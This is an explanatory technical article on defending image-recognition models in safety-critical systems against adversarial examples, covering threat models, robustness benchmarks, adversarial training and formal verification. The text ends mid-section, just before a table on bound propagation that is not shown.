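# Defending machine learning in safety-critical systems against adversarial attacks: mitigation and model hardening

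## Attacks on machine-learning models and the two ways to defend

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a computer has fitted to examples. Such models steer vehicles, analyse medical scans and monitor industrial plant for signs of trouble. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice, but it can also be visible and look harmless, such as stickers on a road sign.

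Research on adversarial attacks is older than the deep neural networks (models built from many layers of simple units) that made it well known. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a filter while keeping it readable. About ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues found that image-recognition networks fail on changes the eye can barely detect, and coined the term "adversarial example". They were trying to interpret what the networks had learned, not working on security, and had expected only visible changes to an object or its background to change a network's answer.

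A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. A braking system that acts on a camera's output is safety-critical, unlike a spam filter. Defenders of such a system want to prevent accidents, and a wrong answer from the model is only one step towards an accident. They can therefore try to prevent wrong answers or keep them from causing harm. Model hardening means changing the model or its training so that it gives right answers under attack. Mitigation, in the narrow sense, means detecting an attack or limiting its effect without making the model itself harder to fool.

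### Why small changes add up

The simplest model that shows the effect is a linear classifier. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and picks one class if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. Suppose the inputs are the brightness of 1,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.03 brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the rest. Changing each pixel by the full 0.03 adds 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 to the score, so the 1,000 pixels together add 1.5. This raises a score of −1 to +0.5 and flips the answer, although no pixel changed by more than 3% of its range.

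Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalize this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a largest shift of ε per input, the score can move by up to ε × m × n. For the same limit on each pixel, the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

The shifts are damaging because of their direction. If each pixel in the example moved up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the effects on the score would cancel. The score would typically change by about 0.047 (0.0015 times the square root of 1,000), roughly a thirtieth of the change the attacker achieves with shifts of the same size.

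Goodfellow and colleagues checked the argument on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, a large shift that still leaves the digits readable to people. Deep networks have no single weight per pixel, so for these they used the gradient, which is the slope of the model's error with respect to each pixel. Their "fast gradient sign method" moves every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the error. A shift of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, changed a large network's answer on a photograph.

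It is less certain that near-linear behaviour is why deep networks fail. The experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this explanation because the networks were markedly non-linear even very close to an input, and more so in the attack's direction than in a random one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists several rival explanations, including that models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help to tell the classes apart but that a small change can overturn. A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), found no consensus. The worked example therefore proves that a large number of inputs is enough to make a model vulnerable, but not that this is why any particular network fails. The lack of an agreed cause makes defence harder, but it does not hinder attackers, because following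 the gradient works either way.

### What the attacker may know and change

Any claim that a model resists attack depends on a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as having the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Researchers usually express what the attacker may change as a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the threat model allows under a stated measure of size. The two most common measures are L-infinity and L2. L-infinity is the largest change to any single input, so the attack in the example has an L-infinity size of 0.03. L2 is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the same attack, that is 0.03 × √1,000, or about 0.95.

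The choice of measure determines which attacks are allowed. An L2 budget of 0.95 would let the attacker change one pixel almost from black to white and leave the other 999 alone, which an L-infinity budget of 0.03 would not allow. That change would be a poor use of the budget against this classifier, because it would move the score by less than 0.05. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), an attacker needs an L2 change just over the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector to defeat a linear classifier. In the example, that threshold is 1 ÷ 1.58, or 0.63, well within the budget of 0.95.

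Researchers set a budget for how much an input may be changed because it is convenient, but real attackers have no reason to stay within it. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be altered as little as possible. They argue that an attacker will make whatever changes the situation permits to get the most confident wrong answer, and recommend that testers raise the budget in steps and plot how accuracy falls. They did this with the vision system of a humanoid robot, iCub, which had learned to recognise 28 kinds of object. A defence that rejected unfamiliar inputs helped only while the changes were small. At larger budgets, the network's internal signals for an altered image of a laundry detergent bottle matched those for a cup, though the image still looked nothing like a cup.

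Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data. Few outsiders know this much. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst attacker it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send the model inputs and see its outputs, or build a substitute model and attack that, relying on the result to fool the original too. This often works, and recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker always knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an image classifier knows its task and that its inputs are pixels.

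A physical attack changes the scene that a sensor records rather than the data file. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass as somebody else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Such an attack has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, which makes it harder than editing pixels. But a sticker can change a small patch of the image by any amount, so an L-infinity budget describes it badly. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) point out more generally in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that a threat model defines a hypothetical attacker, who may not resemble anyone who might really attack a given system.

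### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. The two can differ widely. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.03). An ordinary, unhardened model has 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The top entry, trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is only about one percentage point lower than the ordinary model's, but it still fails on more than a quarter of the images under attack.

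Robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it, because every input that the attack fails to break is counted as robust. The usual test had been projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the model's error, brings the image back within the budget if it has gone outside, and repeats. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives two common reasons for PGD to fail. Testers had to choose a step size and often chose a poor one. Some models also produce scores so large that the gradient rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided all of one such model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers. PGD then broke far more of the images, which showed that the model's apparent robustness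 had come from the rounding.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now the standard test suite. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail on it:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD again, with a measure of error that does not depend on the scale of the scores, aimed at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
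- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that will alter the answer.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's developers had published, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. For example, one RobustBench entry scores 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once testers add examples made against a different model. Researchers still rely on the suite, as in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), but its figures are best read as upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

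### Attackers and random faults

Safety engineers' long experience is mostly with parts that fail by chance. They estimate how often each fault occurs and add spares until the combined risk is acceptable. If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in a million times.

The one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses the moment and place and may find one object that defeats both sensors together. Testing with random disturbances is not much help either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise as strong as their attack, and the attack still caused errors on 86.2% of the digits with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. The error rate under attack for a network trained without noise was 89.4%. Hours of trouble-free driving are also weak evidence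 of safety against an attacker, who looks for conditions that don't occur in ordinary driving.

Much of the literature covers the two kinds of failure separately. Vassilev and colleagues exclude ordinary inaccuracy, which involves no adversary, from their taxonomy. The people responsible for a vehicle or an infusion pump cannot exclude it, because either kind of failure can cause the same injury.

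### Mitigation and hardening

The division between hardening and mitigation comes from an older one between proactive and reactive defence. Biggio and Roli illustrate it with spam. Around 2005, spammers began putting their messages inside images, where text filters could not find them. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts the text. Spammers then added noise to the images, and filter makers turned to visual features. This is reactive defence, in which each side learns from the other's last move. It cannot stop an attack that nobody has seen before. A proactive designer simulates likely attacks and builds countermeasures before the system goes into service.

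The older terms, reactive and proactive, describe when the defender acts, while hardening and mitigation describe what the defender changes, so the two divisions do not line up exactly. Biggio and Roli classify spotting new attacks in the field and frequently retraining on them as reactive. They classify robust learning as proactive, along with detectors built in advance to reject inputs unlike the training data, so detection appears in both categories.

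Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe proactive and reactive security as two schools of thought. They compare proactive security to guarding a precious object in a vault with thicker walls, which makes theft harder, and reactive security to a good alarm, which helps the owner notice a theft and put things right sooner. They want both, but find that proactive security can make attacks harder to detect. If a classifier accepts only a narrow range of inputs, an attacker who manages to evade it has had to imitate legitimate inputs so closely that the defender can no longer tell the two apart. Their cases come from cybersecurity, where a filter can let some bad messages through, learn from them and recover. A car may not be able to recover from an error, so an alarm is useful there only if something can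 respond to it immediately.

Official sources use the terms differently again and count hardening as a kind of mitigation. *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with countermeasures, that the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date. Its entry "Predictive AI Model Hardening", last revised in July 2026, advises developers to build models that "maintain intended performance when presented with adversarial examples", whether the alteration is digital or physical. The suggested techniques include training on attacks, more robust architectures and methods that certify a model's answers. The catalogue lists hardening as one "mitigation" among many, alongside input detection, the cleaning of inputs and the use of several independent sensors. NIST uses the word just as broadly. The three "mitigations" that Vassilev and colleagues consider most promising against adversarial examples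 are adversarial training, randomized smoothing (which takes the most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification. All three concern the model's own resistance, so none is mitigation in the narrow sense.

Researchers also disagree about whether hardening is proactive. Biggio and Roli classify retraining on simulated attacks as proactive. Serban and colleagues observe that most published defences protect against small changes within a fixed L2 or L-infinity distance of an input. Because that threat is already known, they write, one can argue that most of the literature is reactive. They drop the distinction and instead sort defences by position into "guards", which inspect or clean an input before it reaches the model, and "defences by design", which alter the model. These categories roughly match mitigation and hardening, but they omit protection that acts after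 the model has produced an output, such as a monitor that stops a vehicle.

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "known attack". A model that truly resists every change up to ε also resists algorithms that nobody has written yet, so Biggio and Roli's label fits if an attack is a particular algorithm. If an attack is instead a kind of change, the model is protected only against the kind its designers chose, and a rotated image or a sticker may still defeat it. Designers of safety-critical systems cannot choose what an attacker will try, so the stricter reading of Serban and colleagues is more useful for these systems.

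Defenders of these systems take four positions. Some train the model on attacks until it resists them. Others want a certificate proving that no change to a given input, within a stated limit, can alter the model's answer. A third group expects attackers to fool the model sometimes and concentrates on detecting attacks and responding quickly. A fourth designs the surrounding system so that a fooled model cannot cause an accident. They disagree about whether hardening a model against one kind of change protects it against unforeseen kinds, and about which defences still work once the attacker has studied them. They also disagree about how much harm such attacks do outside the laboratory, whether several defences together are stronger than the best of them alone, and how much evidence to demand before a system enters service.

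## Training the model on attacks

The most direct way to harden a model is adversarial training, which means attacking the model while it learns. The developer alters each batch of training images to fool the current model, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered images right. Each adjustment changes the model slightly, so the developer has to compute new attacks for every batch.

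Supporters of adversarial training value it because it directly reduces the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input, so the protection doesn't depend on anybody noticing an attack. The trained model can have the same structure as an ordinary one and process an image just as quickly. A vehicle that must brake within a fraction of a second therefore needs no extra component that could fail, delay its response or raise a false alarm.

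Adversarial training has also lasted. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, an adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 still has 44.04% robust accuracy. Three defences from 2019 and 2020 used other methods: one restricted the network's internal features (0.28% robust accuracy), one regularized its Jacobian, the table of its gradients (0.26%), and one trained it to cluster images (0%). The ten highest entries all contain an adversarially trained network.

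Early versions of adversarial training were weaker. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet, more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and made models more robust to single-step attacks. They also found "label leaking", in which a hardened model did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack used the correct label to choose its direction, which left a regular pattern in the altered image that the model learned to exploit. Later developers trained on attacks with several steps.

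### The inner attack and the outer update

Madry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimization with a maximization inside it. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, still give it as the standard form:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part finds the weights that keep the loss low under those changes.

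Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers search for a good answer with PGD, the attack that testers also use. In detail, the steps are:

1. Start from a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step, α, in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so a pixel with a gentle slope moves as far as one with a steep slope.
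4. Bring any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that now ranks first on CIFAR-10, using attacks of ten steps of 2/255 each and a budget of 8/255. Eight steps can move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other, so ten leave some room for a change of direction.

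A model with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its score is 6 times the first input minus 5 times the second, and a positive score means "pedestrian". An image of a pedestrian has inputs of 0.50 and 0.40, so its score is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, and the model classifies it correctly. The attack has a budget of 0.10 and a step of 0.06, and it starts from the unaltered image to keep the arithmetic short.

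The usual loss for such a model is ln(1 + e^−score), or 0.31 here. Its gradient is about −1.61 for the first input and +1.34 for the second, so the attacker lowers the first and raises the second. After one step, the inputs are 0.44 and 0.46. The score drops to 0.34 and the loss rises to 0.54, but the model is still right. A second step would take the inputs to 0.38 and 0.52, each 0.12 from its starting value. Projection brings them back to 0.40 and 0.50. The score is now 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1, so the model misses the pedestrian.

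The developer then updates the weights, using the altered image and the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −0.21 and −0.26. Subtracting it, again with a learning rate of 1 for simplicity, changes the weights from 6 and −5 to about 6.21 and −4.74. The score on the altered image rises from −0.1 to 0.12, so the model detects the pedestrian again. In a model this simple, the same altered image is still the worst that the budget allows, so the model is now robust to any alteration of the original image within that budget. In a deep network, the new weights may have made the model vulnerable to a different alteration, which is why training repeats the attack for every batch.

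PGD may miss the worst change, so training a model to resist it does not prove that the model is robust. The model can still learn to resist attacks stronger than the one used in training. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on ten-step PGD and tested it on CIFAR-10 within the same budget. Its clean accuracy was 85.04%. Its robust accuracy was 49.12% under 20-step PGD, 47.51% under 100 steps and 44.28% under AutoAttack, a drop of about five points from the weakest of these attacks to the strongest. All of them stay within the L-infinity budget used in training, so these results do not measure protection against other kinds of change.

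### TRADES and the choice between two kinds of error

A model can fail under attack for two reasons. It may get the image wrong even without an attack, or it may get the image right but only narrowly, so that a change within the budget is enough to flip the answer. Plain adversarial training doesn't separate the two, because it looks only at the loss on attacked images. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each its own term:

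loss on the clean image + β × largest shift in the model's output under attack

The second term measures how much the model's probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one, whether or not either set is right. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets match. The number β sets how much this difference counts relative to an ordinary mistake.

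Suppose two models classify an image that has two possible classes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the clean image and 0.60 under attack. The second gives it 0.80 and 0.75. Their clean losses are 0.105 and 0.223, and their shifts are 0.226 and 0.007. The total loss is the clean loss plus β times the shift. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the totals are 1.24 and 0.26, so training favours the second model, which changes less under attack. With β = 0.1, the totals are 0.13 and 0.22, so training favours the first, which does better on the clean image.

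RobustBench lists a network trained with each method, both using the WideResNet-34-10 design. The network of Madry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, and the TRADES network has 84.92% and 53.08%. The TRADES network is about two points less accurate on clean images but nine points more accurate under attack. Attacks turn its correct answers into wrong ones on 32% of all test images, compared with 43% for the Madry network.

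Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a different training method. Raising that method's trade-off parameter lowered clean performance and raised robust performance in both networks tested. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites evidence that some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate hide a TRADES model's gradients, so a developer who tunes β should not judge the result by PGD alone.

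### Where the results stand

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 73.71% for the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. Adding MeanSparse, a post-training step that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals, raised the same network's AutoAttack score to 75.28%. An attack tailored to that step reduced the score to 73.10%, and RobustBench uses the lowest established figure.

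MeanSparse showed a similar pattern in two other tests. It raised another CIFAR-10 network's AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but a tailored attack reduced the score to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the score from 42.67% to 44.78%, and a tailored attack reduced it to 42.25%. In all three cases, the network scored lower under the tailored attack than it had under AutoAttack without MeanSparse, so the apparent gain is probably an artefact of the test.

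Robustness is much harder to get with ten times as many classes. The leading CIFAR-100 network in RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a top entry with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, but at a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR. That entry also uses MeanSparse and was tested only with AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy may be a few points too high.

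In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared two families of modern networks and found that minor design changes had a large effect on robustness. The most notable change was in the first layers, where a short series of convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) replaced a step that cuts the image into separate patches.

Bunzel notes that the most recent model on the leaderboards dates from 2024. Some later work has developed add-ons for smaller networks. Gonçalves and colleagues rescale a network's internal signals, which raises the accuracy under attack of the ResNet-18 above from 44.28% to 47.28% and lowers its clean accuracy by 0.67 points. Other researchers have put hardened networks inside larger systems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that take both images and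 text, and compares their encoders, which turn images into numbers for the rest of the model. On one test, a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder scored 75.46 on clean images and 28.4 under attack at 4/255. With the best of the adversarially trained encoders, it scored about three points lower on clean images (72.38) but almost thirty points higher under attack (57.82), a better tradeoff than most classifiers offer.

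### What data, size and computing power have bought

Making a model larger does not harden it. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, at three sizes (21, 86 and 300 million parameters) on finding matching photographs of buildings. Without a defence, all three versions scored below 1.6% under every attack.

Larger networks and additional training data both help when the developer trains on attacks. Two networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard share a design, WideResNet-70-16, but their developers added different synthetic images to the training data. The 2021 network used 100 million images and reached 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy. The 2023 network used 50 million images from a better generator and reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. Image quality seems to have mattered more than quantity, though the two teams' training methods may have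 differed in other ways.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects systematically. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results (B and E also depend on image quality). The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

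The formula implied that the previous leading network was too large for its training data. That network had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%, while one with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computing power on more images, reached 71.59%. The formula also predicts that a developer can make up for halving a model's optimal size with about 10% more training. This matters for a vehicle or a medical device because its on-board computer has to run the model for years, whereas the developer trains it only once.

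Even with perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy is projected to level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The most robust model so far used just over 10^21. Extrapolating across a factor of a billion is risky, and a better training method would change the curve, but the estimate is high enough to rule out waiting for cheaper computers as a plan.

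To find out why the curve levels off, three members of the team examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. They and GPT-4 classified 727 of these images as invalid, meaning the altered image no longer clearly showed its original subject. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. Assuming people would classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

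The sample was small, with only three colleagues judging photographs 32 pixels square, and the images were designed to fool the network, not the colleagues. The result still changes how to read the leaderboard, because part of the missing 26% seems to come from the test. It does not show that hardened networks see as people do, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues against that conclusion, based on a study of hardened ImageNet models, including 17 from RobustBench.

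### What hardening costs

Developers of hardened models usually publish clean and robust accuracy but leave out how well an ordinary model would have done. Bunzel supplies that figure for 186 models. One comparison is with an ordinary model of the same or a closely related design, which comes closest to isolating the effect of the training. The table gives the average results, with the gaps in percentage points.

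| Test and budget | Hardened models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean gap, similar design | Clean gap, identical design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −8.52 |

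The last column is the safer one to use. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published figure for the same design and used one for a related design instead, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of the much deeper WideResNet-70-16. The averages also include models dating back to 2018. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of hardened models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, so somebody choosing a model now would lose less accuracy than the table's averages suggest.

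The loss in accuracy is larger when robust models are compared with the best ordinary model of any design. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail it by an average of 5.85 points, and the ten most robust ImageNet models by 13.06. This comparison mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in design and data, so it is weak evidence about the method itself. It does reflect a manufacturer's choice, because a manufacturer can use any ordinary model, not only the counterpart of a hardened network.

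Adversarial training also takes more computation. Each step of the inner attack needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times the computation of an ordinary one. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier took a few per cent of the computation that their estimation method gives for the language model Llama 7B. Three entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that focus on faster training have 43% to 45% robust accuracy, about the same as the 2018 network and almost 30 points behind the leader. A manufacturer that retrains its model every few months to cover new roads or new scanners has to repeat the extra computation each time.

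### Must robustness and accuracy conflict?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that making a model robust to attacks must lower its accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel summarizes their analysis as showing that this trade-off is inherent and not a sign of poor training. The argument depends on the difference between features that an attacker can reverse and those that an attacker cannot.

Suppose a model must tell two classes apart. One strong feature points to the correct class 90% of the time, and no change within the attacker's budget can alter it. There are also 10,000 weak features, each mostly noise with a standard deviation of 1, but leaning towards the correct class by 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but their sum leans by 300 with a standard deviation of 100, which identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each weak feature by 0.06 can make it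 lean by 0.03 towards the wrong class instead. A model that relies on the sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time, while a model that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

This limit applies to any model, regardless of its size or how much data it is trained on. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a model has to overrule the strong feature in at least nine out of ten cases where that feature is wrong. But an attacked input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a normal input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The model will overrule the strong feature on those attacked inputs too, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 9%.

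The proof is sound, so the dispute is about whether real images are like the example. Human perception is the best evidence that they are not. Except for the invalid images above, a person recognises a horse both before and after a change of 8/255 per pixel, so the features that survive an attack must usually be enough to identify it. On this view, hardened models lose clean accuracy because they have too little data or capacity to learn those features well, and better training should recover it.

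The leaderboards partly support this view. The leading CIFAR-10 network of 2024 beats the 2018 one by about 6.5 points on clean images and almost 30 under attack, whereas if the conflict were fixed, robust accuracy could rise only as clean accuracy fell. In Bunzel's matched comparisons, two hardened models beat their ordinary counterparts by about 0.4 points each. Those comparisons may overstate how well the hardened models do, because about a quarter of the hardened CIFAR-10 models had extra training data, and the same images might have improved an ordinary network too.

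Robey's experiments show that the conflict is real for a developer with a fixed network and set of images. Better data and designs have eased it over the years, most clearly on the ten-class test. The 14-point gap on CIFAR-100 gives little reason to expect the conflict to disappear soon from tasks with many similar classes, such as telling road signs apart.

A developer can also combine the outputs of two networks. MixedNUTS, another entry in RobustBench, does this with an ordinary network and a hardened one. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 83.08%, compared with 75.22% for the leading single network, while its robust accuracy is slightly lower, at 41.80% compared with 42.66%. However, the second network has to run on every image, so the developer gives up one of the main advantages of adversarial training.

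### Errors on ordinary inputs

In a safety-critical system, losing accuracy on clean inputs is itself a safety problem. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and vehicles, describes how a misclassified object leads to faulty reasoning, then an unsafe plan, then a dangerous action. The chain is the same whether or not an attacker caused the first error. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so each extra tenth of a percentage point of error adds about 108 misclassified frames an hour. Many of these errors will be harmless because the next frame corrects them, but they occur on every journey, and most journeys involve no attacker.

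On the leaderboard, the best hardened CIFAR-10 model gets 6.32% of clean images and 26.29% of attacked images wrong, while the ordinary model gets 5.22% and 100% wrong. By these figures, the hardened model makes fewer errors overall only if more than roughly 1.5% of inputs are attacks. The best ordinary model gets only 0.5% of clean images wrong. If it also fails on every attacked image, the threshold rises to about 7%, a higher rate of attacks than most operators would expect.

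Object detectors, which vehicles use to locate pedestrians and other cars, make the calculation harder because they have to place a box around each object as well as name it. Their loss has one part for position and another for class, and the inner attack can target either. Li and colleagues cite an attack by Thys and colleagues that uses patches to hide objects from a detector or make its boxes inaccurate. To harden a pedestrian detector against it, a developer would define S as all changes within a small region, optimize a patch in each training frame to hide the pedestrian, then update the weights so that the detector finds the pedestrian again. VanillaBench covers only image classifiers, so the developer would have to measure the loss of clean accuracy on the detector's own task.

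Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful, which favours the ordinary model. Its mistakes on clean images happen when the images are hard, often where little depends on the answer. An attacker can wait for a junction where missing one pedestrian would cause serious harm. Whether hardening is worth the lost accuracy on clean images therefore depends on how much more harm an error does when an attacker chooses it than when it happens by chance, which accuracy doesn't measure.

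## Proving that a model resists attack

Testing can show that a hardened model fails, but not that it will never fail. A model that survives AutoAttack may still fail against an attack tailored to it, as the networks with MeanSparse did. A certificate proves that no change to an input within a set budget will alter the model's prediction. Because the proof covers every such change, however an attacker finds it, it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet and attackers who know every weight in the model.

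Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right and for which a proof exists that no allowed change to the input would alter the answer. Better proof methods can only raise this figure, whereas better attacks can only lower a model's measured robust accuracy. The model's true accuracy against the worst allowed changes lies between the two. A figure that later attacks cannot reduce is valuable for a vehicle or an aircraft that will stay in service for 20 years, and supporters of certificates will give up some clean accuracy to get it.

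### Exact verification

Most networks in this field use ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If an engineer knew which neurons had positive totals, the network would reduce to linear equations, and standard software could check whether any allowed input gives a wrong answer. But 300 neurons have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible combinations of positive and non-positive totals. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to checking networks with general-purpose solvers.

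*Reluplex* (2017) presented an algorithm that avoids most of these combinations. It searches for a counterexample, meaning an allowed input that breaks the required property. If a complete search finds none, the property holds. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) outlines the method, which in simplified form has four steps:

1. Write every weighted sum as a linear equation, and treat each ReLU's input and output as two separate unknowns.
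2. Find values that satisfy all the equations, ignoring for now the rule that links a ReLU's input to its output.
3. Look for a neuron that breaks the rule, such as one with an input of −2 and an output of 3. Set the output to 0 or the input to 3, then adjust the other values until the equations hold again.
4. If the same neuron keeps breaking the rule, split the problem into two cases, one with a positive input and one without, and solve each separately.

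The saving comes from delaying the last step, because many problems need few splits or none.

The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories. One property, for example, is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

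These checks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, a quarter of the total. Each counterexample is a flight situation in which a network breaks a rule that engineers wrote for it, even with no attacker involved.

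### Following bounds through the network

Bound propagation is faster because it tracks ranges of values instead of examining cases. It starts from the range that each input value can take under attack and calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer. If the correct class has the highest score for every combination of scores within the final ranges, the input has a certificate.

If an attacker can move a anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 and b anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that computes 2a − b has a lowest value of 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and a highest value of 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. Its range of [1.2, 1.8] is exact. Ranges in the next layer can be inexact, because the method keeps only the two ends of each range and not the inputs that produced them. The table shows this in a small network where u and v are the neurons of the first layer, and s and t are those of the second.

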